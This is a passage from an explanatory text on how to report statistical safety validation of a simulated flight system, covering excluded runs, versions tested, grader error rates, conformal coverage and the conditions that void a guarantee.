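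| Grader | The simulator's distance calculation, with the results of a check against measured distances |
| Known failures | Any unrepaired failures from earlier searches, with their conditions |
| Expected use | 10,000 flights a year, so up to 20 expected failures at the limit |

Excluded runs can change the result substantially. If 15 of the 1,497 simulations had stopped early and the tester had left them out, a careful reader would count them as possible failures, and the limit would rise to about 1.5%. The number of versions tested matters just as much, because a reader can't correct for a choice among versions that the report doesn't mention. If a person or a language model judged the outcomes, the report should give the share of known failures that this grader missed and the number of known failures used to measure it.

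For a conformal result, the report should also define the score, give the size of the calibration set, and specify whether the coverage is an average over calibration sets or holds with a stated confidence for the one used. Every report should list the changes that would invalidate the guarantee, such as a software update, a new flying site or a different type of obstacle.
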